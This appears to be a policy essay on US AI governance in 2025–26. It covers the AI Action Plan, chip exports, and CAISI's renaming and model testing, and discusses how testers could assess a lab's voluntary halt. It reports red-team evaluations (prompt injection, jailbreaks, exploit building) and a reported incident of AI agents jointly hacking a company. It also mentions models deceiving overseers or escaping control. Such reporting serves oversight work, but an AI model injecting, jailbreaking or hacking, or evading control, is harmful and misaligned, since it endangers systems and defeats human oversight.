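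The administration's decisions on chips are hard to reconcile with the race Vance described. He promised in Paris to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than anything the company could sell there under the previous restrictions, and thezvi thought DeepSeek lacked better chips.

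Selling Nvidia's chips to China makes more sense if dominance means market share. Chinese developers who train their models on these chips pay an American company and give Chinese chipmakers less business. Vance's first commitment, to keep American technology the world's gold standard, also fits this meaning. Because Executive Order 14179 does not define dominance, officials can defend the sales as a gain in market share and still criticize a lab's pause as a loss of technical lead. But anyone who accepts the sales accepts that some of America's lead is worth giving up for other advantages, and a lab that pauses could say it is giving up some of the lead for safety.

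### Building and hand-wringing

Vance said that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building reliable power plants and chip factories. He criticized allied countries for shutting down industry and reliable sources of power just as AI companies needed both.

Vance was right that AI needs a great deal of physical infrastructure, and his opponents largely agreed. A month before the speech, Biden had signed an order to speed up data center construction, which, as Brundage notes, tied energy and security together. In Paris, Macron announced new investments and said that Europe was "in the race".

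But construction and safety work compete for few resources. A team that tests a model for help with biological weapons doesn't delay a power plant. Most construction would continue during a halt, since a lab that pauses a training run has no reason to stop work on a data center that will open a year later.

Vance endorsed one kind of caution when he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Brundage took this to include model weights and trade secrets. He was encouraged, and called security in some respects "the new safety", a neglected problem that needs early investment and has support in both parties. Labs' safety frameworks also cover security, and thezvi found it to be the strong point of Amazon's. A lab that stopped work because it couldn't protect its weights from foreign spies would be acting on a concern Vance had raised.

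### Restraint that a company chooses

The restrictions on AI development that Vance attacked came from governments or from people asking governments to act. He warned that overregulation would deter innovators "from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He assumed that innovators would take those risks if governments left them alone, and didn't consider that a company might decide to stop because of its own test results.

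By the time of the summit, all the major Western labs had issued safety frameworks, which thezvi called the likely concrete legacy of the earlier summits. Under Microsoft's framework, as he summarized it, the company won't deploy a dangerous model until it has found a way to make it safe, and will stop development if things are bad enough. Vance neither praised nor criticized these frameworks.

R Street's defense of the speech comes closest to addressing a lab's voluntary halt. R Street says that interest groups at earlier summits "looked to slow or even pause the development of AI systems", and that Vance had made clear the US government wanted no part of those efforts. It doesn't say whether this covers a lab that pauses on its own. Its principle of permissionless innovation would seem to protect such a lab, because if a company doesn't need permission to launch a model, it doesn't need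 permission to withhold one either.

Vance's closing story suggests a less tolerant view of a lab's voluntary halt. He described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword in Paris the day before, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. He then said that if "we" took the wrong approach to AI and chose to "hold ourselves back", it would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He was addressing governments, so he probably meant their policies. But a leading lab that stopped work would also hold its country back, at least for a while, and the harm he feared would not depend on who made the decision.

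Vance added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Brundage thought this might leave room for light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted to reading between the lines. Vance didn't say in Paris which concerns he would keep, or what a company should do if one proved justified. When he discussed pausing AI in a later interview, his answer depended on whether China would pause too.

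## What the AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells agencies to do

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, five months after Vance spoke in Paris. The plan came out under the names of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. It opens with the premise that the United States is in a race for AI dominance, and it quotes Vance's warning about paralyzing a promising technology.

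The plan gives federal agencies what it calls "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver" and does not bind companies. An agency can act on a recommendation only under powers it already has, and it usually needs money as well. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the writing and oversees the results, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the plan uses only tools the federal government has and consists mostly of near-term steps.

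The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. The authors sort them into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These are the ones that matter most to frontier labs:

| Recommended action | Pillar | Who carries it out | Power or means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and repeal rules that hinder AI | Innovation | OSTP, White House budget office | Oversight of agencies' rules |
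| Review past Federal Trade Commission cases | Innovation | Federal Trade Commission | Power to reopen its own orders |
| Support open-weight models | Innovation | Commerce Department, National Science Foundation | Grants, shared computers, meetings |
| Study how to understand and control AI | Innovation | Defense Department's research agency (DARPA) | Research funding |
| Secure priority computing for the military | Innovation | Defense Department | Agreements with cloud companies |
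| Speed up data-center permits | Infrastructure | Environmental and land agencies | Environmental law, federal land |
| Prepare for AI incidents | Infrastructure | Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense | Guidance and response playbooks |
| Enforce chip export controls | Diplomacy and security | Commerce Department | Export-control law |
| Test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | Diplomacy and security | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute | Voluntary agreements with labs |
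| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Diplomacy and security | Agencies that fund research | Conditions on grants |

Apart from export controls and consumer protection, these powers mainly affect companies that want something from the government, such as a contract, grant, permit or lease. A lab that trains a model in a data center that is already built and sells it to private customers in the United States could ignore most of the plan.

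### Rules that hinder AI

The AI Action Plan tells OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and OSTP did so in September 2025. The plan gives the larger job to the Office of Management and Budget, which is to work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including guidance documents and agreements between agencies.

This search goes much wider than the one Trump ordered in January, which covered only what agencies had done under EO 14110. But the AI Action Plan's word "unnecessarily" makes it easier for an official to defend a rule than January's "may be inconsistent with", because he can argue that the rule slows AI for a good reason. The plan's criticism of EO 14110, that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", is also milder than Trump's later word, "paralyze". The plan extends the search to the states as well,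 by suggesting that agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary funding.

The plan told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to check that investigations begun under Biden did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider its past orders on the same ground. One of those orders concerned Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, including a feature that produced customer reviews and testimonials. In 2024 the commission, then under Lina Khan, concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help customers post fake reviews, and a consent order banned Rytr from offering it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*. The FTC set that order aside on 22 December 2025 after deciding that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the ban burdened innovation.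 The law blog Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* calls this the commission's first action to implement the plan.

The plan may not have changed the outcome, because the commission's two Republicans had voted against the ban in 2024, but it did change the stated reasons. The FTC's *Rytr Order* says the plan "requires" the commissioners to review past orders. The *AI Action Plan* only recommended this, and Congress set up the commission to act independently of the White House.

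By October 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had nonetheless opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would form an anticompetitive "moat", a warning close to the one Vance had given in Paris.

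### Open models and the decision to release

The plan supports open-weight models partly for practical reasons. Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, companies and agencies can use them without sending sensitive data to an outside vendor, and researchers can examine the weights. The plan also says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that the leading ones should be American.

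The AI Action Plan does not tell anyone to publish a model. It says that developers should decide for themselves "whether and how to release" a model, open or closed, and urges the government to create a "supportive environment" for open ones. That decision is between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private while selling access. Leaving it to developers looks like reassurance for labs that sell access, which might have worried that a government so keen on open models would press them to give their weights away.

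Read literally, "whether" also covers a decision not to release a model at all, and a lab that withholds one could quote the line in its defense. But the clause is only half a sentence, and the plan creates no rights and attaches no action to it. The plan also never discusses a lab that stops training or withholds a model because of a safety test. The line describes the law as it already stood under Biden.

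The administration has since intervened in a release at least once. In June 2026 it used a temporary export control to limit non-Americans' access to a new Anthropic model, after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards, as the Wilson Center reports. Despite the line in the plan, officials restricted a model that its developer had chosen to offer, though that is different from forcing a developer to offer one.

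Most of the promised support concerns computing power. A startup that needs a lot of it often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud company. The AI Action Plan proposes spot and forward markets, where the startup could buy computing for immediate use or later delivery, as traders do with commodities. A year later, no federal market of this kind existed, though Nvidia and six financial institutions had announced preliminary agreements on private financing platforms. By then, the National Science Foundation's shared research resource had supported more than 600 research teams. The foundation had also committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to a project at the Allen Institute for AI that will build open models for science.

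### Data centers, and computers for the military

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan appeared, turning some of its recommendations into instructions, several with deadlines. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), or Executive Order 14318, covers any AI data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Related projects, such as transmission lines and chip factories, can also qualify, for example if their sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

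Environmental law requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, but agencies can exempt types of action that normally do little harm. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exemptions that could help data centers and told them to work on new ones. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the funding alone does not trigger a study. Large projects can enter FAST-41, a program that puts federal permits on a public timetable. The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to offer sites on land they control.

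By late August 2026, data-center projects in Richmond and Ohio had entered FAST-41, and the Energy Department had selected four of its own sites. The Wilson Center found no completed data center, new megawatts or shorter permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blames this mostly on how hard it has become to build anything large in America. Thirteen months is also a short time to build a data center, so the lack of finished ones is still weak evidence of whether the order works.

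The AI Action Plan also recommends that the Defense Department reach agreements with cloud companies that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The military would then have the chips it needed in a major conflict without bargaining for them. CSET thought this stood out among the plan's military proposals, most of which concern staff and procedures.

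The recommendation concerns computers and gives the military no claim on a lab's models or its staff's work. It would still affect labs that rent chips, because a provider that had signed such an agreement might have to take capacity from a training run. The plan uses contracts for this purpose and mentions the Defense Production Act only as one of several sources of money for manufacturing. The Wilson Center's account of the first year does not mention any such agreement.

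### Exports

The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Executive Order 14320, pursues dominance in the sense of market share. It told the Commerce Department to set up a program within 90 days and invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for particular countries or regions. A package must include chips and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Proposals that Commerce selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. By 27 August 2026, the department had received 78 applications but had not publicly named any selected package.

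The AI Action Plan is much stricter about China. It calls denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". It tells the Commerce Department to explore chips that can verify their own location, work with intelligence agencies on tracing diverted chips, and develop controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also allows for tariffs against allies that supply what the United States withholds.

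Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who had promoted location checks, welcomed this part of the plan. They also saw a contradiction in it. The administration had just allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, reasoning that Chinese companies should build on American technology, but the plan mostly describes allies doing so. IAPS concluded that officials disagreed among themselves.

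AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on six unnamed sources, that Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried it out. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war, while the treasury, defense and state secretaries wanted them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then.

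On November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule on a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of smuggling, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist. By then lawmakers were criticizing Lutnick for the delay, and members of both parties wanted to write tighter chip controls into the annual defense bill.

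### Ideology as a condition of sale

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and fails to fix the problem must pay for the removal of its model.

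Vance had promised in Paris to keep American AI free of ideological bias. In this order Trump limited that promise to federal purchases, writing that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Labs that don't sell to the government can ignore the order, but those that do have a reason to apply its principles to all their products, since maintaining a separate federal version costs money.

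The AI Action Plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, though CSET observed that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

### The safety content

The AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain a particular output. It recommends a DARPA program, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping AI systems under human direction) and robustness (resisting attack). It says unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. A researcher worried about catastrophe and a general who wants a reliable tool would want much of the same work, though they might disagree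 about how much of it is enough.

The AI Action Plan treats weapons and cyber risks as real. It expects the most powerful AI systems to pose new national security risks soon, and it assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test for these together with the labs. According to the plan, dangers found in American models are a preview of what adversaries will have, because America leads in AI. Test results are therefore useful to the government even when the lab can be trusted with its model.

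The plan told agencies to prepare for AI incidents. NIST was to help response teams develop standards and portable equipment for AI failures, and the federal cybersecurity agency was to revise its playbooks. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a center for sharing warnings about AI threats to power, water and other critical infrastructure. Christopher Covino of IAPS thought this was a strong start but wanted a standing group to coordinate the federal response when one incident hits several industries.

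The recommendation on DNA is the most demanding. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist suppliers, and someone trying to build a pathogen could order parts of it the same way. A 2024 federal framework, issued under Biden, already required many recipients of life-science funding to use suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The AI Action Plan calls for extending that rule to every institution with federal research money, enforcing it instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", and having suppliers share information about suspicious customers. By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found neither the enforcement mechanism nor the information sharing, though it allows that some work may not be public.

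### How far the plan moved from safety

Groups that follow AI risk closely mostly liked the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) praised ten features, most of them about security, testing or control, and added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies put it into practice. IAPS called it a "very promising start". Nonnecke, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, placed many of the plan's provisions within an emerging bipartisan consensus in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. She was less happy with the provisions on state funding and "objective" models, which she thought officials could use to punish states or developers they disliked. CSET found the early reaction largely positive and suggested this was because the plan adopted many ideas from the more than 10,000 public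 comments submitted. CSET regretted that the plan left out immigration, which Google and others consider essential for attracting talent.

These reviewers had reason to be pleased, because the plan continues much of the testing work that Biden's order began. "From safety toward dominance" is therefore a poor description of its research agenda.

Biden required American labs to report large training runs and test results, and the plan contains nothing similar. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the plan calls for close monitoring of foreign developers but asks for little openness from domestic ones, whose unreleased models may be the most advanced in the world. The plan's section on frontier risks names cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities, but not models that evade human control through deception, which Biden had included. Two of Delaney's colleagues, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien,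 wrote that the focus on beating China plays down the threat to both countries from powerful systems outside anyone's control. They suggested that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make models easier to supervise, such as reasoning in language people can read.

Trump's choice of orders shows the same priorities, since all three promoted American AI or policed its politics. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked at the time whether the security recommendations would get orders too. She expected agencies with shrinking budgets to struggle to carry them out without one. The recommendations later got two national security memoranda, on government access to advanced models, secure computing and cloud security, and then the June 2026 order on early access, which labs can decline.

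The delivery record is less clear evidence of neglect. Of the 103 recommendations, the Wilson Center judged seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and it could not verify the other 33 from public information. Agencies made the most progress where they only had to publish a document or open a program, and the least where they needed construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. This pattern held for power lines and export deals as much as for DNA screening. Among the security recommendations, testing had advanced furthest because CAISI already had staff who could do it. All three evaluations the Wilson Center cites are of Chinese models.

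## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI: how federal testing of models changed

The AI Action Plan put CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in charge of testing frontier models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had renamed the office on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name.

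Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he said the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Writing the next day, Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory. He thought the administration was still committed to standards but had shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

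### What the new mandate kept and changed

| Duty | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with labs | Voluntary agreements with labs, for unclassified tests |
| Risks to look for | AI safety in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Guidance | How to evaluate models and reduce their risks | How to measure and improve security, and voluntary industry standards |
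| Adversaries' models | Not an announced aim | Test them, track who adopts them, look for backdoors |
| Foreign governments | Work with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST |

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the office's primary role was "more or less the same". That is fair from the labs' perspective, since they dealt with the same agency on the same voluntary terms, and CAISI remained their main contact in the government.

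The word "demonstrable" narrows the office's work. A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by giving a model a flawed program and watching whether it breaks in. Demonstrating in advance that a model will deceive the people running it or escape their control is much harder. Biden had named that danger in EO 14110, and Lutnick left it off his list. But Lutnick introduced the list with "such as", so the office could add other risks as evidence arrived. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in a July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face. After that hack, a director who wanted to test for loss of control could reasonably call the risk demonstrable.

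CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation is in tension with its other duties. Officials who measure the risks of American models must now also argue abroad that rules on those models are unnecessary, and a worrying test result makes that argument harder. CAISI has still cooperated with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the two have since published joint work.

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the office's consortium of companies, universities and other groups, from the AI Safety Consortium to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, which still include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security. The consortium is hard to judge under either name, because NIST never published records of its meetings or accomplishments.

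### How a test runs

CAISI tests unreleased American models with the lab's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements from 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report based on Euronews. OpenAI confirmed that it had given CAISI GPT-5.5 before launch. Officials did not name the other models.

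CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, describes the method in detail. The testers used the American models through cloud services, without holding the weights. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, CAISI used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. The refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed in place. The public can't get these versions, so this access is a large part of what the government gains from staying on good terms with the labs.

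The Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI downloaded them and ran them on its own cloud servers without needing anyone's consent. To catch mistakes in its setup, it checked that it could reproduce the developer's published scores on two tests.

In one of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, testers give a model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, each with up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the available milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 41%, Opus 4.8 reached 38% and GLM-5.2 reached 21%.

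CAISI tests safeguards separately, on the publicly available versions of the American models. In the cyber version, testers submit 30 openly malicious requests. They then repeat the requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)), where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability and δ*ⱼ* is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

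CAISI can test models and report the results, but like its predecessor, it can't make a lab submit a model or delay a launch. It may get some indirect influence from an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST announced that CAISI would support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement, so a company that wants federal customers has a reason to care about CAISI's results.

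The office is also small. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that staff had left.

### What CAISI has published

The detailed reports that CAISI published from September 2025 to July 2026 are about Chinese models.

| Published | Model | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
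| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Best US model ahead on almost every one |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks, plus censorship | Best Chinese model yet, but behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Level with a US model released 6 months earlier |
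| After 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Exploit building and simulated network attacks | Far behind leading US models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first of these reports, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow them. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, which is a bad sign for the United States if dominance means market share.

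CAISI's later findings did not always favor American companies. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost, but by May 2026 that advantage had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 with the closest American model on price and ability, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its decision to include that comparison suggests that CAISI was not only trying to please Lutnick.

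The estimate of an eight-month gap depends on which tests are used. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which developers could not have trained on. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent. On a well-known public science test, they scored 96 and 90 percent. This suggests that public benchmarks overstate how close DeepSeek has come, though outsiders can't check a private test. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

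The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put Z.ai about four months behind on cyber. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build working exploits when testers presented this as a technical task. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

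UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a newspaper account, gives its ExploitBench score as 32 percent, against an average of 76 for the top American models. The testers also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A post on Damus reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may matter more to a defender than the average, since attackers can try as often as they like.

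### The order Trump dropped and the one he signed

At first the White House left testing to the Commerce Department. It took more interest after April, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that finds flaws. By late May a White House team had spent months negotiating an order to increase oversight. An early unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

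Under the resulting plan, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, had persuaded Trump to drop it in a last-minute call. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted and that Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then urged Trump to sign a slimmer version.

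He did so on 2 June, without a public ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable differences from the May draft. The final order cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters had to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay and then "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

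The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review with these parts:

- a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks;
- a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify;
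- a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

The partners matter because labs now release their most dangerous models in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organizations so they could repair their own systems, then expanded the group to about 200. Trump's order gives the government a say in who belongs to such a group but, according to Mondaq, sets no criteria for choosing members. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

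*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release. Trump himself had not ordered such tests before, but CAISI had already been running them during his presidency, including on GPT-5.5. The order is narrower than CAISI's mandate. Only cyber ability can make a model "covered", so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon but weak at hacking would fall outside it.

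### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet at the White House to discuss it, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again.

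Trump's order requires the cyber benchmarks to be classified. This is reasonable because a detailed test of hacking ability could serve as a guide to hacking. The order does not require the framework to be classified. Publishing the framework's rules would let the public see which labs are expected to take part, how long reviews last and what happens when a model does badly, without revealing any test.

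### From CAISI to CAISSI

The order left CAISI in a weak position. Trump didn't mention the center in it, and the commerce secretary only has to be consulted, through NIST. The following week, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* in the Hindustan Times. Testing continued inside the center, but White House officials also had it take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's power.

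The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the ban on publishing, so the ban was not complete. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, which would fit the way Lutnick used the results, but none has explained why these reports were published. In August members of Congress began asking why reports had stopped.

In April the White House forced out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

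The office's latest name came from an order Trump signed in late September, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that researchers already use the term for AI that surpasses humans at every task, which no current model does. By 12 October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

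On that date CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Around April, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

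Observers disagree about whether this is bad for the center. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the center prominence and money, which it lacks, with $10 million a year and no permanent director. Both could happen. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump created in October, has 120 days to recommend policy on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI's place may therefore change again in early 2027.

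The administration continued safety testing in 2025, but it renamed the testing office and narrowed its brief. Top officials became much more interested in testing in 2026, but their focus on hacking moved authority toward agencies that work in secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. The public lost more than the government did, because the government may still learn a lot about a model's dangers from secret tests, but outsiders can't tell whether it acts on what it learns.

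### What the testers could know about a halted model

CAISI's usefulness during a voluntary halt depends on how far the model got before the lab stopped. If the lab had finished the model and shared it, CAISI would have test scores and could tell the president whether the model's abilities were as alarming as the lab claimed. CAISI's tests of Mythos Preview produced this kind of evidence. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking, and on ExploitBench it scored well above every other model in CAISI's comparison. That result supports Anthropic's caution, and it comes from testers with no stake in the company's reputation.

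Federal testing is harder to apply to a model that a lab stops halfway through training. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the government about models "under development", so a lab could submit a partly trained copy. But the 30 days of government access are counted back from the date the lab plans to give the model to trusted partners, so a lab that has halted without a planned date has no such period. Unless the unpublished framework adds something, the government would see the model only if the lab offered it. CAISI accessed the American models in its July report through cloud services. If it accesses unreleased models the same way, a lab could end a test by switching off access.

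The reason for the halt also affects how much testers could check. They could test a claim that a model had become too good at finding software flaws, but they could do less if the lab stopped because its agents had behaved badly while working. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, and that older methods check only the final result. An agent can book the right flight and do something harmful on the way. ExploitBench and PortBench would miss that harm because they score what a model achieves.

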